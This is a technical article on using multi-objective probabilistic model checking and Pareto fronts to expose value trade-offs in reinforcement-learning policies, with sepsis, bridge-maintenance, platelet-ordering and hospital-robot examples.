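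Some of these bounds are easy to misread. The lowest achievable probability of dying without first having severe organ dysfunction is 0.05, which Gross describes as the result under "the most favorable policy". But a policy can also lower this probability by letting the patient's organs fail before death, so the policy that attains the minimum may not be favourable to the patient.

Gross then trained a network and built its induced Markov chain. The chain had all 717 states but only 35,045 transitions, compared with 112,821 in the full model. These are the main results for the trained policy:

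| Property | Probability |
|---|---|
| The patient survives | 0.8751 |
| The patient survives without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors | 0.2159 |
| The patient at some point receives maximum fluids and no vasopressors | 0.5414 |
| The patient at some point receives the maximum of both | 0.1029 |

Survival matches the best possible value to four digits, but this is less impressive given how much help the network had in training. It first learned to copy an optimal policy that Storm had computed. It then practised on 25,000 simulated patients while a safety mechanism called a shield replaced every suboptimal treatment with an optimal one. Without this help, the five standard algorithms that Choudhary and colleagues tried reached survival values between 0.79 and 0.86. The other rows are more informative because they show quantities that the reward didn't include. Two policies with the same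 survival could differ greatly in how many patients they give the most aggressive treatment.

### Which inputs a result depends on

These probabilities describe what the policy does to patients but not which facts about them it responds to. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) investigates this by combining model checking with the removal of connections from a network. To test one input by *feature pruning*, the program sets all the connections leading out of it to zero, so that the input cannot influence the action. It then rebuilds the induced Markov chain and recomputes the property's probability. The change in the probability measures how much that result depended on the input.

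Under the sepsis policy, survival fell most when Gross removed the input feature for the total amount of fluid that the patient had received in the previous four hours. A second test shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the states and recorded how often the network changed its action. The previous fluid dose again ranked first, in 93.4 percent of states.

Gross concludes that the policy may have learned simply to continue or adjust the last dose, largely ignoring how well the patient's organs are working. This does no harm in the model, because past doses are correlated with the patient's condition in the records. That correlation might not hold at a hospital with different dosing habits. The survival figure can't be used to detect this problem, since it is already as high as it can be.

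This finding is real, but part of it has a less alarming explanation. The network receives only about 700 different descriptions, one for each cluster of patients. It may use the last dose mainly to tell the clusters apart, and then apply the right treatment for each. Setting an input to zero is also a rough test, because zero isn't the same as "unknown" and can produce a description that fits no patient. Neither point makes the policy safe to use elsewhere, because a policy that identifies patients by an incidental feature will go wrong when that feature changes.

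No clinician tested these results. Gross claims no expertise in medical interpretation and leaves involving clinicians to future work. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using their model to guide treatment, and its data also contain errors. Of the values at stake, the study measured only survival and treatment intensity under the trained policy. It did not report how often patients treated under that policy survive without severe organ dysfunction, although it had computed the best and worst possible rates. The model does not include side effects or discomfort.

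### Bridges and blood platelets

The trade-off between cost and safety is more explicit in a second study, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), in which an agent maintains three bridges over 20 years. Inspectors rate each bridge from 9 (excellent) down to 0 (failed). Each year, the agent can do nothing to a bridge at no cost, or pay 1 unit for a minor repair, 2 for a major repair or 4 for a replacement. Its budget is 10 units for every four years. For each year without a failure, the agent earns a reward of up to 1, less a deduction for what it spends.

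Under the trained policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails is 0.0355. The probability that at least one reaches a critical condition is 0.119, and the probability that at least one reaches a poor condition is 0.362. The probability that the budget ever runs out is about one in a million, which Gross takes as a sign of conservative spending.

The probability of an empty budget may be a poor measure of thrift, because the budget counts as empty only if exactly nothing is left. The policy's most common choice costs 4 units, so two years of it leave 2 units, too little for the same repairs in the third year. If the policy chooses them anyway, the simulator substitutes the first affordable action on its list, which is to do nothing on any bridge. The money would then never run out, however often the policy chose repairs that the budget couldn't cover. The probability of choosing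 an unaffordable repair would be a better measure, and the model already contains the information needed to compute it.

Another test in the same study exposed a more serious flaw. Gross altered the network's input so that the year always appeared to be one of the last four, and the probability of failure rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754. The policy had learned to save on repairs towards the end because the reward did not penalise a collapse in year 21. Checking the property with the altered input thus revealed that the reward had left out the interests of anyone who crosses the bridges after year 20.

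The study doesn't report expected spending, so it doesn't directly compare spending with the risk of collapse. The closest it comes is a what-if test that replaced every minor repair with a major one. This raised the probability of an empty budget about nineteenfold, to 22 in a million. The deterioration rates are partly invented, and Gross leaves working with bridge engineers for future research.

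*COOL-MC* (2026), Gross's companion paper on blood platelets, checks an ordering policy for two opposing risks. A blood bank that orders too few platelets runs out, and one that orders too many throws some away because they keep for only a few days. Under the trained policy, stock runs out within 100 days with probability 0.029 and fills the store with probability 0.0105. In about half of the cases where stock runs out, it drops from at least five units to none in a single day, so the staff get no warning. The paper uses a full store as its sign of over-ordering and does not report how many platelets expire, even though expiry is the waste that training penalised.

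Pruning the input for the freshest platelets made running out more than eleven times as likely, while the risk of a full store depended most on the input for the oldest platelets. An input that seems unimportant for one value may be crucial for another, so each property needs its own pruning test.

### Better combinations that stay out of sight

Each of these figures describes only one policy. If the hospital had only the ward route's 0.95 and 0.60, it could not tell whether the robot woke people because punctuality required it or because the policy was badly designed. The chain for the ward route would be the same whether or not a policy at (0.95, 0.80) existed.

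The studies partly make up for this by computing the best possible value of each property on the full model, when that model is small enough.

| Property | Trained policy | Best value for this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patient survives | 0.8751 | 0.8751 |
| Some bridge fails | 0.0355 | 0 |
| Bridge budget runs out | 0.000001 | 0 |
| Platelets run out | 0.029 | 0.0000000003 |
| Platelet store is full | 0.0105 | 0 |

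The right-hand column shows that the bridge and platelet policies leave room for improvement on each property, but its entries may come from different policies. For example, an agent that never repairs anything can easily keep its budget from running out, and one that never orders platelets will never fill the store. The zeros therefore don't establish that any single policy avoids both dangers, or show how much of one danger a policy would have to accept to reduce the other.

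Changing a policy by hand and checking it again can reveal a better one. In the platelet study, replacing every order of 14 units with an order of 6 reduced the probability of running out from 0.029 to 0.0287 and the probability of a full store from 0.0105 to 0.0103. The altered policy is better on both measures as printed, though the differences are small enough for rounding to matter. Gross similarly found that the bridges were no more likely to fail if every replacement was changed to a major repair, which cost half as much. But someone had to think of trying these changes. With 31 order sizes, there are 930 ways to swap one size for another throughout, and most policies differ from the trained one by far more than a single swap.

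## Computing the Pareto front

When the full MDP fits in memory, a model checker can compare all policies on several objectives at once, so nobody has to guess which change to a policy might help. In the platelet study, it could have computed the lowest probability of running out among all policies that fill the store with probability at most 0.0105. A result far below the trained policy's 0.029 would mean that this policy runs out more often than it needs to.

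### Three queries

Forejt and colleagues define three kinds of multi-objective query, all of them about what one policy can do on every objective together.

An *achievability query* checks whether a single policy can meet a given bound on every objective. The staff might ask whether the robot can be on time with probability at least 0.85 and wake nobody with probability at least 0.75. The answer is no, but it would be yes if the second bound were 0.74.

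A *numerical query* gives bounds for all objectives except one and asks for the best value of the one left over. An example from PRISM's *Multi-objective properties*, a page of the tool's manual, is

multi(R{"time"}min=? [ C ], R{"energy"}<=1.45 [ C ])

which asks for the lowest expected total time among policies whose expected energy use is at most 1.45.

A *Pareto query* returns the whole front. It suits a choice between values better than achievability and numerical queries do, because anyone who poses a numerical query has to set limits before seeing what must be given up to meet them. The front also answers later achievability and numerical queries about the same objectives with no further model checking. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) compared the available software and found that the model checkers Storm, PRISM and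 EPMC all answered achievability and numerical queries, but EPMC could not compute fronts and PRISM could do so only for two objectives.

### A linear program over action counts

There are too many policies to check one by one. Twenty states with three actions each already allow about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, and policies that choose actions at random add more. Etessami and colleagues avoid this problem with a program whose unknowns are y(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during a run, rather than the action it takes in each state.

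These counts have to balance. On average, an agent leaves each state exactly as often as it enters it, if the start of the run counts as an entry. For every state s other than the targets,

Σₐ y(s, a) = α(s) + Σ P(s′, a′, s) · y(s′, a′)

where α(s) is the probability that the run starts in s and the second sum runs over all states s′ and their actions a′. No count can be negative. A run stops when it reaches a target, so it enters a target at most once, and the expected number of entries is simply the probability of getting there. Both the constraints and the objectives are therefore sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. That makes the whole problem a linear program, a type of problem for which efficient solvers have existed for decades.

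A solution to the linear program gives a policy. In state s, the agent chooses action a with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of the counts for all actions in s. Etessami and colleagues prove that some policy reaches the targets with the required probabilities exactly when the linear program has a solution with those values. The proof covers policies that remember everything that has happened so far, so no policy can achieve a combination of probabilities that the program misses. States from which no target is reachable must be deleted first, since an agent could circle among them forever and push the counts to infinity.

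On the ward, the robot stands at the door once and makes one decision, so its three counts add up to one. Leaving out the states in between, the two objectives are

on time = 0.95 · y(ward) + 0.70 · y(corridor) + 0.80 · y(wait)

nobody woken = 0.60 · y(ward) + 0.95 · y(corridor) + 0.80 · y(wait)

If the staff require a probability of at least 0.81 that nobody wakes, the best solution is y(ward) = 0.4, y(corridor) = 0.6 and y(wait) = 0, and the robot is on time with probability 0.80. The robot should choose at random between the two extreme routes and never wait.

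The linear program also shows that the achievable set is *convex*, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This is because if two lists of counts satisfy the balance equations, so does their average. In the earlier three-action example, a coin toss between two actions gave a point on such a line, and a biased coin can mix whole policies in the same way. With two objectives, the front is therefore a chain of straight segments that never bends inwards. The corners come from deterministic policies, as D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues explain in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2026), and the points between them come from policies that choose at random.

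Etessami and colleagues construct models with only two objectives whose Pareto fronts have a number of corners that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of states, so no algorithm can always list the exact front in polynomial time. They also show that, for any error ε, a program can approximate the front in time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε. The program produces a list of achievable points such that every other achievable point r satisfies r ≤ (1 + ε)t for some t on the list. With ε at 0.01, the list contains, for any achievable point, one that is at most about one percent worse on each objective.

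### Closing in on the front

Linear programs for large models use a lot of memory and are poorly suited to deadlines. Forejt and colleagues replaced the single large program with a series of ordinary single-objective problems.

1. Choose weights w₁ and w₂, starting with (1, 0) and then (0, 1), and find a policy that maximises the weighted sum of the objectives.
2. Compute each objective separately under that policy and record the resulting point. Every mixture of recorded points is achievable too.
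3. Record a bound. No policy has a higher weighted sum than the one just found, so every point with a higher sum is out of reach.
4. For each pair of neighbouring points, find where their bounds cross. The area between this crossing and the line joining the two points is still undecided. If it is wider than a chosen tolerance, pick the weights that make the gap as wide as possible and return to step 1. Stop when no such gap is left.

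The ward needs three rounds.

| Weights (on time, nobody woken) | Best policy | Point | Bound for all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Ward route | (0.95, 0.60) | On time at most 0.95 |
| (0, 1) | Service corridor | (0.70, 0.95) | Nobody woken at most 0.95 |
| (0.583, 0.417) | Ward route and corridor tie | Nothing new | Weighted sum at most 0.804 |

After two rounds, the bounds cross at (0.95, 0.95), so the results so far don't rule out a robot that is almost always punctual and almost always quiet. The algorithm chooses the next weights so that the two recorded points have the same weighted sum. Moving from the corridor to the ward route gains 0.25 in punctuality and loses 0.35 in quiet, so the weights must be in the ratio 0.35 to 0.25, which gives 0.583 for punctuality and 0.417 for quiet. With these weights, both routes score 0.804 and waiting scores 0.800. No policy scores higher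 than 0.804, so the new bound runs along the line between the two points, the gap closes and the algorithm stops. The front is the straight line from (0.70, 0.95) to (0.95, 0.60), along which gaining one percentage point of quiet means losing about 0.7 percentage points of punctuality.

To find the best policy in step 1, the model checker turns every objective into a reward. Reaching a target earns a single reward of 1, and something undesirable earns a negative reward. The program then performs *value iteration*. It starts with the value 0 in every state and repeatedly applies

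x(s) ← maxₐ [ Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) ]

where rᵢ(s, a) is the reward for objective i, until the values hardly change. The actions that attain the maximum form the policy. For an objective with a deadline, the program counts back from the deadline one step at a time, so the policy can behave differently as time runs out. Most entrants in tool competitions rely on some version of value iteration, according to Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms*.

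In principle the number of rounds can grow exponentially, but it stayed small in the tests that Forejt and colleagues ran in 2012. One of their models describes agents that form teams to complete tasks. With 907,993 states, computing the front for two objectives took six points and 12.66 seconds on a desktop computer of the time, while the older linear program ran out of memory on the same model. Adding a third objective raised this to 57 points and 141.76 seconds. Each point took between two and three seconds on average with either number of objectives, so nearly all of the extra time came from the additional points needed to cover a surface instead of a line. The model's structure affects the running time as well as its size, since a scheduling problem with 2.5 million states needed about an hour and a half for ten points.

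*Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) describes MOPMC, a newer tool that runs the same kind of computation on graphics processors. For models too large to store, D'Argenio and colleagues instead simulate many randomly chosen policies and estimate a front from the results.

### Should anyone accept a lottery?

Waiting for a clear ward is not on the Pareto front, though it is a sensible compromise, because choosing at random between the other two routes dominates it. Suppose that each evening the robot takes the ward route with probability 0.4 and the corridor with probability 0.6. It is on time with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.80 and wakes nobody with probability 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.81. Waiting gives 0.80 for both, so the random choice is equally punctual and slightly less likely to wake anyone.

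The waiting policy never has the highest weighted sum of the two probabilities, whatever the weights. It scores higher than the ward route only if punctuality counts less than 1.33 times as much as quiet, and higher than the corridor only if punctuality counts more than 1.5 times as much, but these conditions cannot both hold. If a designer trains the robot on such a sum, a well-trained robot will therefore never learn to wait.

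Lotteries also reduce the effect of tightening a hard limit. If the robot must use one of the three deterministic policies, raising the required probability of waking nobody from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers the probability of an on-time delivery from 0.80 to 0.70. If the robot may choose by lottery, the same change lowers that probability from 0.807 to 0.80.

If only the two probabilities matter, there is good reason to prefer the lottery to waiting, because over a year it means three or four fewer disturbed nights for the same expected number of late deliveries. But the result of each draw also affects people on the ward. On a ward-route night the risk of waking somebody is 40 percent, twice the risk under waiting, and on a corridor night three deliveries in ten are late. A nurse whose patient needs a dose at a fixed hour would want to know which kind of night it is, and once she knows, the figure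 of 0.80 no longer applies to her patient. A patient who asks why the robot woke him would learn that its route was chosen by a random draw. The hospital could avoid chance by sending the robot through the ward on two fixed nights out of every five. The averages would be the same, but the whole burden would fall on whoever is in hospital on those nights.

The length of a run also matters, because in the lottery that Forejt and colleagues construct, the agent makes one random choice at the start of a run and keeps to it. A robot whose run covers one night draws again every evening, but if the run covers a month, one unlucky draw sends the robot past the same beds for the whole month.

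Drawing more often is not always possible, though. Etessami and colleagues give a small model that resembles a robot choosing between patrolling one ward forever and leaving it for good to patrol another. If the designers want each outcome to have some chance, the robot has to toss a coin once and remember the result, because a robot that tosses on every round is certain to leave eventually.

On this ward, preferring to wait seems reasonable. The lottery's advantage is one percentage point, probably less than the error in any estimate of how easily patients wake, and waiting offers the same odds every night. The case for lotteries is stronger where the deterministic policies' probabilities are far apart. If the ward required a probability of only 0.70 that nobody wakes, the best deterministic policy would still be to wait, with an on-time probability of 0.80. A lottery could raise that to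 0.879, and about eight percentage points is a lot to give up to avoid randomizing.

Stakeholders who reject lotteries can ask for the front of deterministic policies alone. On the ward, this front consists of the three rows of the original table, including waiting. In general, it is much harder to compute than the front that allows lotteries. Deciding whether a deterministic policy without memory achieves a given point is NP-complete even for two objectives, whereas the same question with random choices takes polynomial time. The weighted-sum algorithm can miss policies like waiting that lie in a dent between two corners. One remedy is to add a yes-or-no variable for each action to the linear program, with exactly one yes in each state. Solvers exist for such mixed programs, but they may have to try very many combinations. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that Storm can analyse deterministic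 policies with limited memory in this setting.

### The priorities that a policy implies

With the front computed, it is possible to work backwards from a policy to the weights that would justify it. The ward route has the highest weighted sum only if

0.95w₁ + 0.60w₂ ≥ 0.70w₁ + 0.95w₂

where w₁ is the weight on punctuality and w₂ the weight on quiet. This simplifies to 0.25w₁ ≥ 0.35w₂, so w₁ must be at least 1.4 times w₂. A hospital that sends its robot through the ward is acting as if one percentage point of punctuality were worth at least 1.4 percentage points of undisturbed sleep. If its managers have told patients that sleep and punctuality count equally, the policy contradicts them. With equal weights, the corridor scores higher than the ward route.

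This is perhaps the most direct way for model checking to expose a value trade-off. The argument uses only the policy's own values and the best values the model allows, so nobody has to inspect the robot's software or ask its designers what they intended. It works equally well for a trained neural network whose reward function is a trade secret.

The implied weights are easy to overinterpret, however. A corner of the front is optimal for a range of weights. The ward route would be best at a ratio of 1.4 and also at a ratio of 100, so choosing it doesn't show whether the hospital values sleep a little less than punctuality or hardly at all. Along the straight segment between the two routes, every lottery implies a ratio of exactly 1.4, whether it sends the robot through the ward on one night in ten or nine nights in ten. Patients would notice that difference, so the point on the segment is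 more informative than the weights.

The ratio also depends on the units and on which alternatives exist. Both of the robot's objectives are probabilities, which makes 1.4 fairly easy to interpret. If one objective were a delay, switching from minutes to seconds would divide its weight by 60 without changing anyone's priorities. If the service corridor were closed, waiting would be the only alternative to the ward route, and the threshold would drop from 1.4 to 1.33.

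Above all, the implied weights don't show why a manager chose a policy. A manager who insisted on an on-time probability of 0.95 would end up with the ward route without weighing punctuality against sleep. Another might have picked it to keep the corridor clear for emergency trolleys, which neither objective measures. The inequality would then overstate how much the hospital values punctuality. It is fairer to show the managers the ratio as a consequence of their choice and ask whether they accept it.

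### Policies below the front

A policy below the front can be improved on one objective without making the other worse. For example, waiting already dominated the policy at (0.75, 0.75). One lottery could raise the probability of waking nobody from 0.75 to 0.88 while keeping the probability of being on time the same, and another could raise the probability of being on time from 0.75 to 0.843 without waking anyone more often. Every point on the front strictly between these two lotteries is better on both objectives. People who disagree about how much sleep matters can therefore agree to reject the original policy, although they still have to decide which of these points to choose.

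Such a policy has no implied weights, because no weights make it the best choice. Its losses are therefore weak evidence about its designer's values. When it wakes more patients than the corridor policy does, only part of that harm is needed for its punctuality, and the rest improves nothing that the model measures. The front separates these two parts, which matters for the trained policies in the bridge and platelet studies. There, the best value of each property on its own did not show whether the observed risks were needed to improve something else or were avoidable.

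A policy may also fall below the front because it serves a value that nobody included, as with the policy that happened to avoid the patient with dementia. It may have to be deterministic, or it may have less information than the model assumes. The policies used to compute the front have access to the complete state, including whether each patient is asleep, which a real robot might be unable to tell in the dark. Andriushchenko and colleagues call this assumption of complete information a major shortcoming of ordinary MDPs. Some models drop the assumption, but for them even whether some policy reaches a target with more than a given probability is undecidable in general. The ordinary front then shows what a better-informed robot could do, and some of the distance below it may be a reason to buy better sensors.

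A model checker can show that a policy is wasteful by producing a better one, which it can take from the algorithm's recorded points. To show that a policy is efficient, or that a painful trade-off is unavoidable, it has to rule out every other policy, and it relies on the algorithm's bounds to do this. An error in a bound is therefore more worrying than an error in a recorded point.

### When the tools disagree

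Model checkers sometimes give wrong answers about whether a combination of values is possible. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave Storm, PRISM and EPMC 46 achievability queries about probabilities and expected totals. All three tools use the algorithm of Forejt and colleagues by default, yet they gave inconsistent answers on 12 of the queries, so at least one tool was wrong each time. The organisers kept these queries in their speed comparison because they could not easily tell which answer was right. The queries were made difficult on purpose by setting each bound at roughly 90 percent of the best value for that objective alone. But stakeholders are likely to want such combinations, because they come close to the best value for every objective.

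For the master's thesis *The State of Multi-Objective Model Checking* (2024), van Wijk traced several mistakes in leading model checkers to their origins and corrected most of them. Van Wijk also reimplemented the algorithms from the most common papers and found mistakes in some of those papers.

A known weakness of the published algorithm is that it stops value iteration when no value changes by more than a small threshold, which was one in a million in the 2012 experiments. A small change doesn't guarantee a small error. For example, a robot that keeps trying a stuck door, which opens on each attempt with probability one in ten million, will eventually get through with probability 1. But value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0000001 in the first round and then stops, because the change is below the threshold. Real models are seldom this extreme, but the direction of the error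 matters. Value iteration that starts from 0 approaches a probability from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Underestimating a recorded point only makes one policy look worse than it is, but underestimating a bound rules out achievable combinations. The staff would then hear that they must sacrifice sleep for punctuality when a policy exists that avoids this trade-off.

D'Argenio and colleagues identify a second problem, which arises in models where the agent can keep circling among some of the states forever. The same query can then mean different things in different tools. Suppose the hospital wants to minimise the battery charge that the robot uses before it delivers, and the robot can stand at the ward door indefinitely without using any charge. Some tools assign an infinite total to a robot that never delivers, because it never reaches its goal. Others add up the charge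 used during the whole run, so a robot that never moves has a total of zero and counts as optimal. According to PRISM's manual, its multi-objective queries add up rewards over the whole run, whereas its single-objective queries usually count them only until the agent reaches a target. D'Argenio and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding models with such loops.

*Tools and Algorithms for Sound Multi-Objective Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hartmanns, Quatmann and van Wijk, 2026) presents a method that addresses these inconsistencies. According to a summary in RWTH Aachen's *1-2-3 Papers at Formal Methods 2026*, it approximates the achievable set from below and above, and the two approximations converge towards sound results. This helps people choosing a policy because each combination can be classed as possible, impossible or not yet decided. If the program stops too early, it leaves a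 wide undecided strip instead of a precise-looking front in the wrong place.

### Certificates

A user can also check the model checker's answers independently. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that return a *certificate* with each answer, a set of numbers that a separate, much simpler program can check. The method covers a large class of properties, including some about endless behaviour, such as returning to the dock again and again.

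In the ward example, the model checker supplies the action counts 0.4, 0.6 and 0 as evidence that (0.80, 0.81) is achievable. The checking program confirms that the counts add up to one and give those two probabilities. This takes a few multiplications and doesn't depend on how the model checker found the counts.

A proof that a combination is impossible must rule out every policy, and the model checker uses weights to do this. To show that no policy achieves (0.85, 0.75), it supplies the weights 0.583 and 0.417. The checking program computes the weighted sum for each of the three actions at the door and finds that none exceeds 0.804, while the requested point has a weighted sum of 0.808. A random mixture of actions can't score higher than the best action in it, so no policy reaches the point. In a larger model, the certificate also contains a number for each state, and the checking program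 confirms that no action leads, on average, to a higher number than that of the current state. This check takes one pass through the model and no search.

Baier and colleagues also extract *witnesses*, which can be a policy or a part of the model that is enough by itself to establish the result. A small part can help an engineer see why an answer holds. If twelve states out of a million guarantee that the robot can be on time with probability 0.80, the engineer can read those twelve and ask the night staff whether the ward works that way.

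## The size of the model and how far the computation reaches

The ward route's Markov chain had ten states, few enough to solve by hand. A model of a realistic ward would have far more. Suppose each of ten patients is either awake or asleep, the robot can be in 50 positions, and its battery has 20 levels. Each state is a combination of all of these, so the model has 2¹⁰ × 50 × 20 = 1,024,000 states. An eleventh patient would double the total. Researchers call this growth *state-space explosion*.

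Checking properties related to values enlarges the state further. To compute a front for two targets, such as "delivered on time" and "somebody woken", the model has to record whether the robot has already reached each one, which can multiply the number of states by four. Checking fairness can add many more states, because it may require a count of wakings for each patient. With four possible counts (none, one, two, and three or more), tracking ten patients multiplies the 1,024,000 states by 4¹⁰, which gives just over a trillion.

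If each state has three actions with four possible next states each, and each transition takes 16 bytes, the original model needs about 200 megabytes and the one with the counts about 200 terabytes. *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2020) points out that the explosion in the number of states affects probabilistic model checking twice, because the program has to store the whole model with its probabilities and then store and repeatedly update a value for every state. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) reports that models of up to about ten million states can be handled comfortably. In its tests, with 16 gigabytes of memory, the standard method failed above 100 million states. Doubling the memory makes room for only one more patient.

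### Ways to avoid storing every state

One way to save memory is to store the model as a *decision diagram*. The program writes each state as a string of bits and represents a set of states as a flow chart that tests one bit at a time, with identical parts stored only once. For example, at least one of the ten patients is awake in 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations. A diagram can represent all of these with ten tests, which check whether the first patient is awake, then the second if the first is not, and so on. For models with a lot of symmetry, this can reduce memory use by orders of magnitude.

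Probabilities remove much of the saving, because the diagram needs a separate end point for each different number. If every sleeping patient wakes with probability 0.8 as the robot passes, one end point is enough for all ten. If the modeller gives each patient a different probability for each of the robot's 50 positions, the diagram may need 500 end points. The values the program computes are even harder to compress. In Hahn and Hartmanns's example of a network protocol with seven states, every state has a different value after five rounds of value iteration, so the diagram saves nothing.

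*A storm is Coming* (2017), an early paper on Storm, found that none of the tool's storage methods was best in every case, and that the fully symbolic method could handle some large models on which a mixed method ran out of resources. According to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), multi-objective model checking, which is used to compute Pareto fronts, works only on an explicit table of transitions. Storm can first build the model as a decision diagram and then convert it, but the table still has to fit in memory.

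A program can also merge states that behave alike. If it made no difference which patients were asleep, the model would need to record only how many were awake, from 0 to 10, and would shrink from 1,024,000 states to 11,000. But the smaller model could not be used to check whether the robot always wakes the patient by the door, because it would no longer track individual patients.

*Partial exploration* leaves out states that the agent is unlikely to reach. *Of Cores* (2019) defines an ε-core as a set of states that the agent leaves with probability less than ε, whatever its policy. With ε at 0.001, a program can ignore everything outside the core and still compute the probability of reaching any state to within 0.001. Such methods sometimes finish in seconds on models where exhaustive ones run out of time or memory. However, they need most of the probability to be concentrated in a small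 part of the model, which Hahn and Hartmanns describe as uncommon in existing case studies. The ward is a poor candidate because if patients doze and wake all night, most of the 1,024 combinations will come up regularly.

Partial exploration also reduces model checking's advantage with rare events. Suppose the robot blocks an emergency trolley on one night in 10,000. A core with ε at 0.001 may contain no state in which this happens, and the computation then shows only that the probability is below 0.001. Estimating it more precisely requires a smaller ε and therefore a larger core.

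*Compositional* model checking splits the model into parts, such as rooms, and analyses each part separately. Identical rooms need only one analysis. But the best way to behave in a room depends on what lies behind its doors. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two policies for a room with two doors. One policy leaves through the first door with probability 0.2 and through the second with probability 0.7. For the other policy, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. Which policy is better depends on the chances of success beyond the doors. If these are 0.8 after the first door and 0.3 after the second, the first policy succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.37 and the second with probability 0.54.

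The earlier of the two papers therefore uses a compositional method, which computes a Pareto front for each room, with one objective per door, and combines these fronts. One test model, a grid of rooms with one-way doors, had 660 million states but was built from only 14 different parts. The standard method ran out of memory on it, while the compositional method took 58 seconds. On a grid with two-way doors and 850,000 states, the standard method took 19 seconds and the compositional method did not finish within the 15-minute limit. Watanabe and colleagues attribute this to parts with more than three exits, whose fronts are hard to compute. Two-way doors can also magnify errors, because the agent may pass through them many times. In one of their examples, an error of 0.008 in one part becomes an error of 0.8 in the whole model.

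The later paper's method avoids computing whole fronts by first estimating what each exit is worth. One variant solved the 850,000-state grid in 32 seconds but ran out of time on the 660-million-state model. Another solved the larger model in 273 seconds but ran out of time on the smaller one. Watanabe and colleagues cannot yet guarantee that the method always finishes.

Hospitals have many similar rooms, which suits this approach, but their two-way doors complicate it. Tracking values complicates it further by adding exits. If the model has to record whether the robot has woken anybody, a room with two doors has four exits, since the robot can leave through either door with or without having woken someone.

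### Estimating a front by simulation

Statistical model checking avoids the memory problem because a simulation needs to store only the current state of the run. This is straightforward for a single policy, but a front requires many policies, and storing a table of a million actions for each would bring the memory problem back.

D'Argenio and colleagues instead store each policy as a single 32-bit number. Whenever a simulated agent has to choose among k actions, the program joins the policy's number to the bits that describe the state and hashes the result into another number. The remainder after dividing that number by k selects the action. Suppose the robot is at the ward door with three actions and the hash function returns 1,000,003. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, which selects the second action, the service corridor, because remainders start at zero. The same policy number always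 gives the same action in the same state, so it defines a complete deterministic policy without a table. The program also adds one bit per objective to the state, so a policy can behave differently once the robot has woken somebody.

There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, a tiny share of the possible policies. With three actions in each of 1,024,000 states, the number of possible policies has nearly 490,000 digits.

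The program then simulates many runs under each sampled policy and computes an average and a confidence interval for every objective. With two objectives, the intervals form a rectangle, or *confidence box*. If the estimates for waiting on the ward are 0.80 for both objectives, give or take 0.01, the most pessimistic corner of the box is (0.79, 0.79). The program forms the convex hull of these corners from all the boxes, which adds all the points that lotteries between the policies can reach. The edge of the hull is a lower limit on the true front, at a stated confidence level.

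For this to hold, all the boxes have to be right at once. A thousand policies with two objectives give 2,000 intervals, and if each had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, about 200 would be. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error among the intervals, so for an overall error of 10 percent, each interval is allowed a 0.00005 chance of being wrong. They also simulate the most promising policies again before computing the final boxes, because a policy might have looked good only by luck. A fair coin would look biased too if someone ran a million series of tosses and reported only the one with the most heads.

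The optimistic corners of the boxes are not an upper limit, because a policy outside the sample may be better than all those in it. If sampling continued forever, the estimates would close in on the true front from both sides, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given time. According to the paper, knowing the chance of having missed a better policy would essentially amount to solving the original problem.

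### How close the estimates come

D'Argenio and colleagues tested three sampling algorithms with various settings on 40 models. They measured error as the smallest factor by which the values on the estimated front must be multiplied (or divided, if lower values are better) to cover the true front. A factor of 1 means no error. On the ward, an estimate containing only waiting, at (0.80, 0.80), would have a factor of about 1.19, because the best value for each objective is 0.95 and 0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.19.

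The table shows some of the results, with ranges from the best setting to the worst. The exact tools had an hour for each model and the sampling algorithms had ten minutes. Where the exact tools ran out of time, the true front is known from how the model was constructed.

| Model | Objectives | States | Exact tool | Sampling | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree, small | 6 | 317 | Over 1 hour | 10 s to 8.4 min | 1.00–1.42 |
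| Fruit tree, medium | 6 | 41,000 | Over 1 hour | 5.4 min to over 10 min | 1.31–1.53 |
| Energy-aware scheduling | 2 | 10.7 million | 15 min | 5.6 to 13 s | 7.30–18.7 |
| Deep-sea treasure | 2 | 26.1 million | Over 1 hour | 2.5 to 28 s | 1.71–3.08 |
| Breakable bottles, small | 3 | 1,160 | 0.1 s | 1.8 to 4.4 s | 1.29–3.09 |
| Breakable bottles, large | 3 | 40.6 million | Over 1 hour | 9.8 to 28 s | 43.5–117 |

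The results for the fruit trees are good partly because the task is easy. In these models, an agent walks down a branching tree to a fruit with six nutrients, and most policies are already close to the front. In the treasure model, a submarine must use more fuel to reach larger treasures in deeper water, and most random policies are poor. A factor of 1.71 after less than half a minute is useful there because the exact tool produced no front in an hour. However, the true front is up to 71 percent better at the estimate's worst point.

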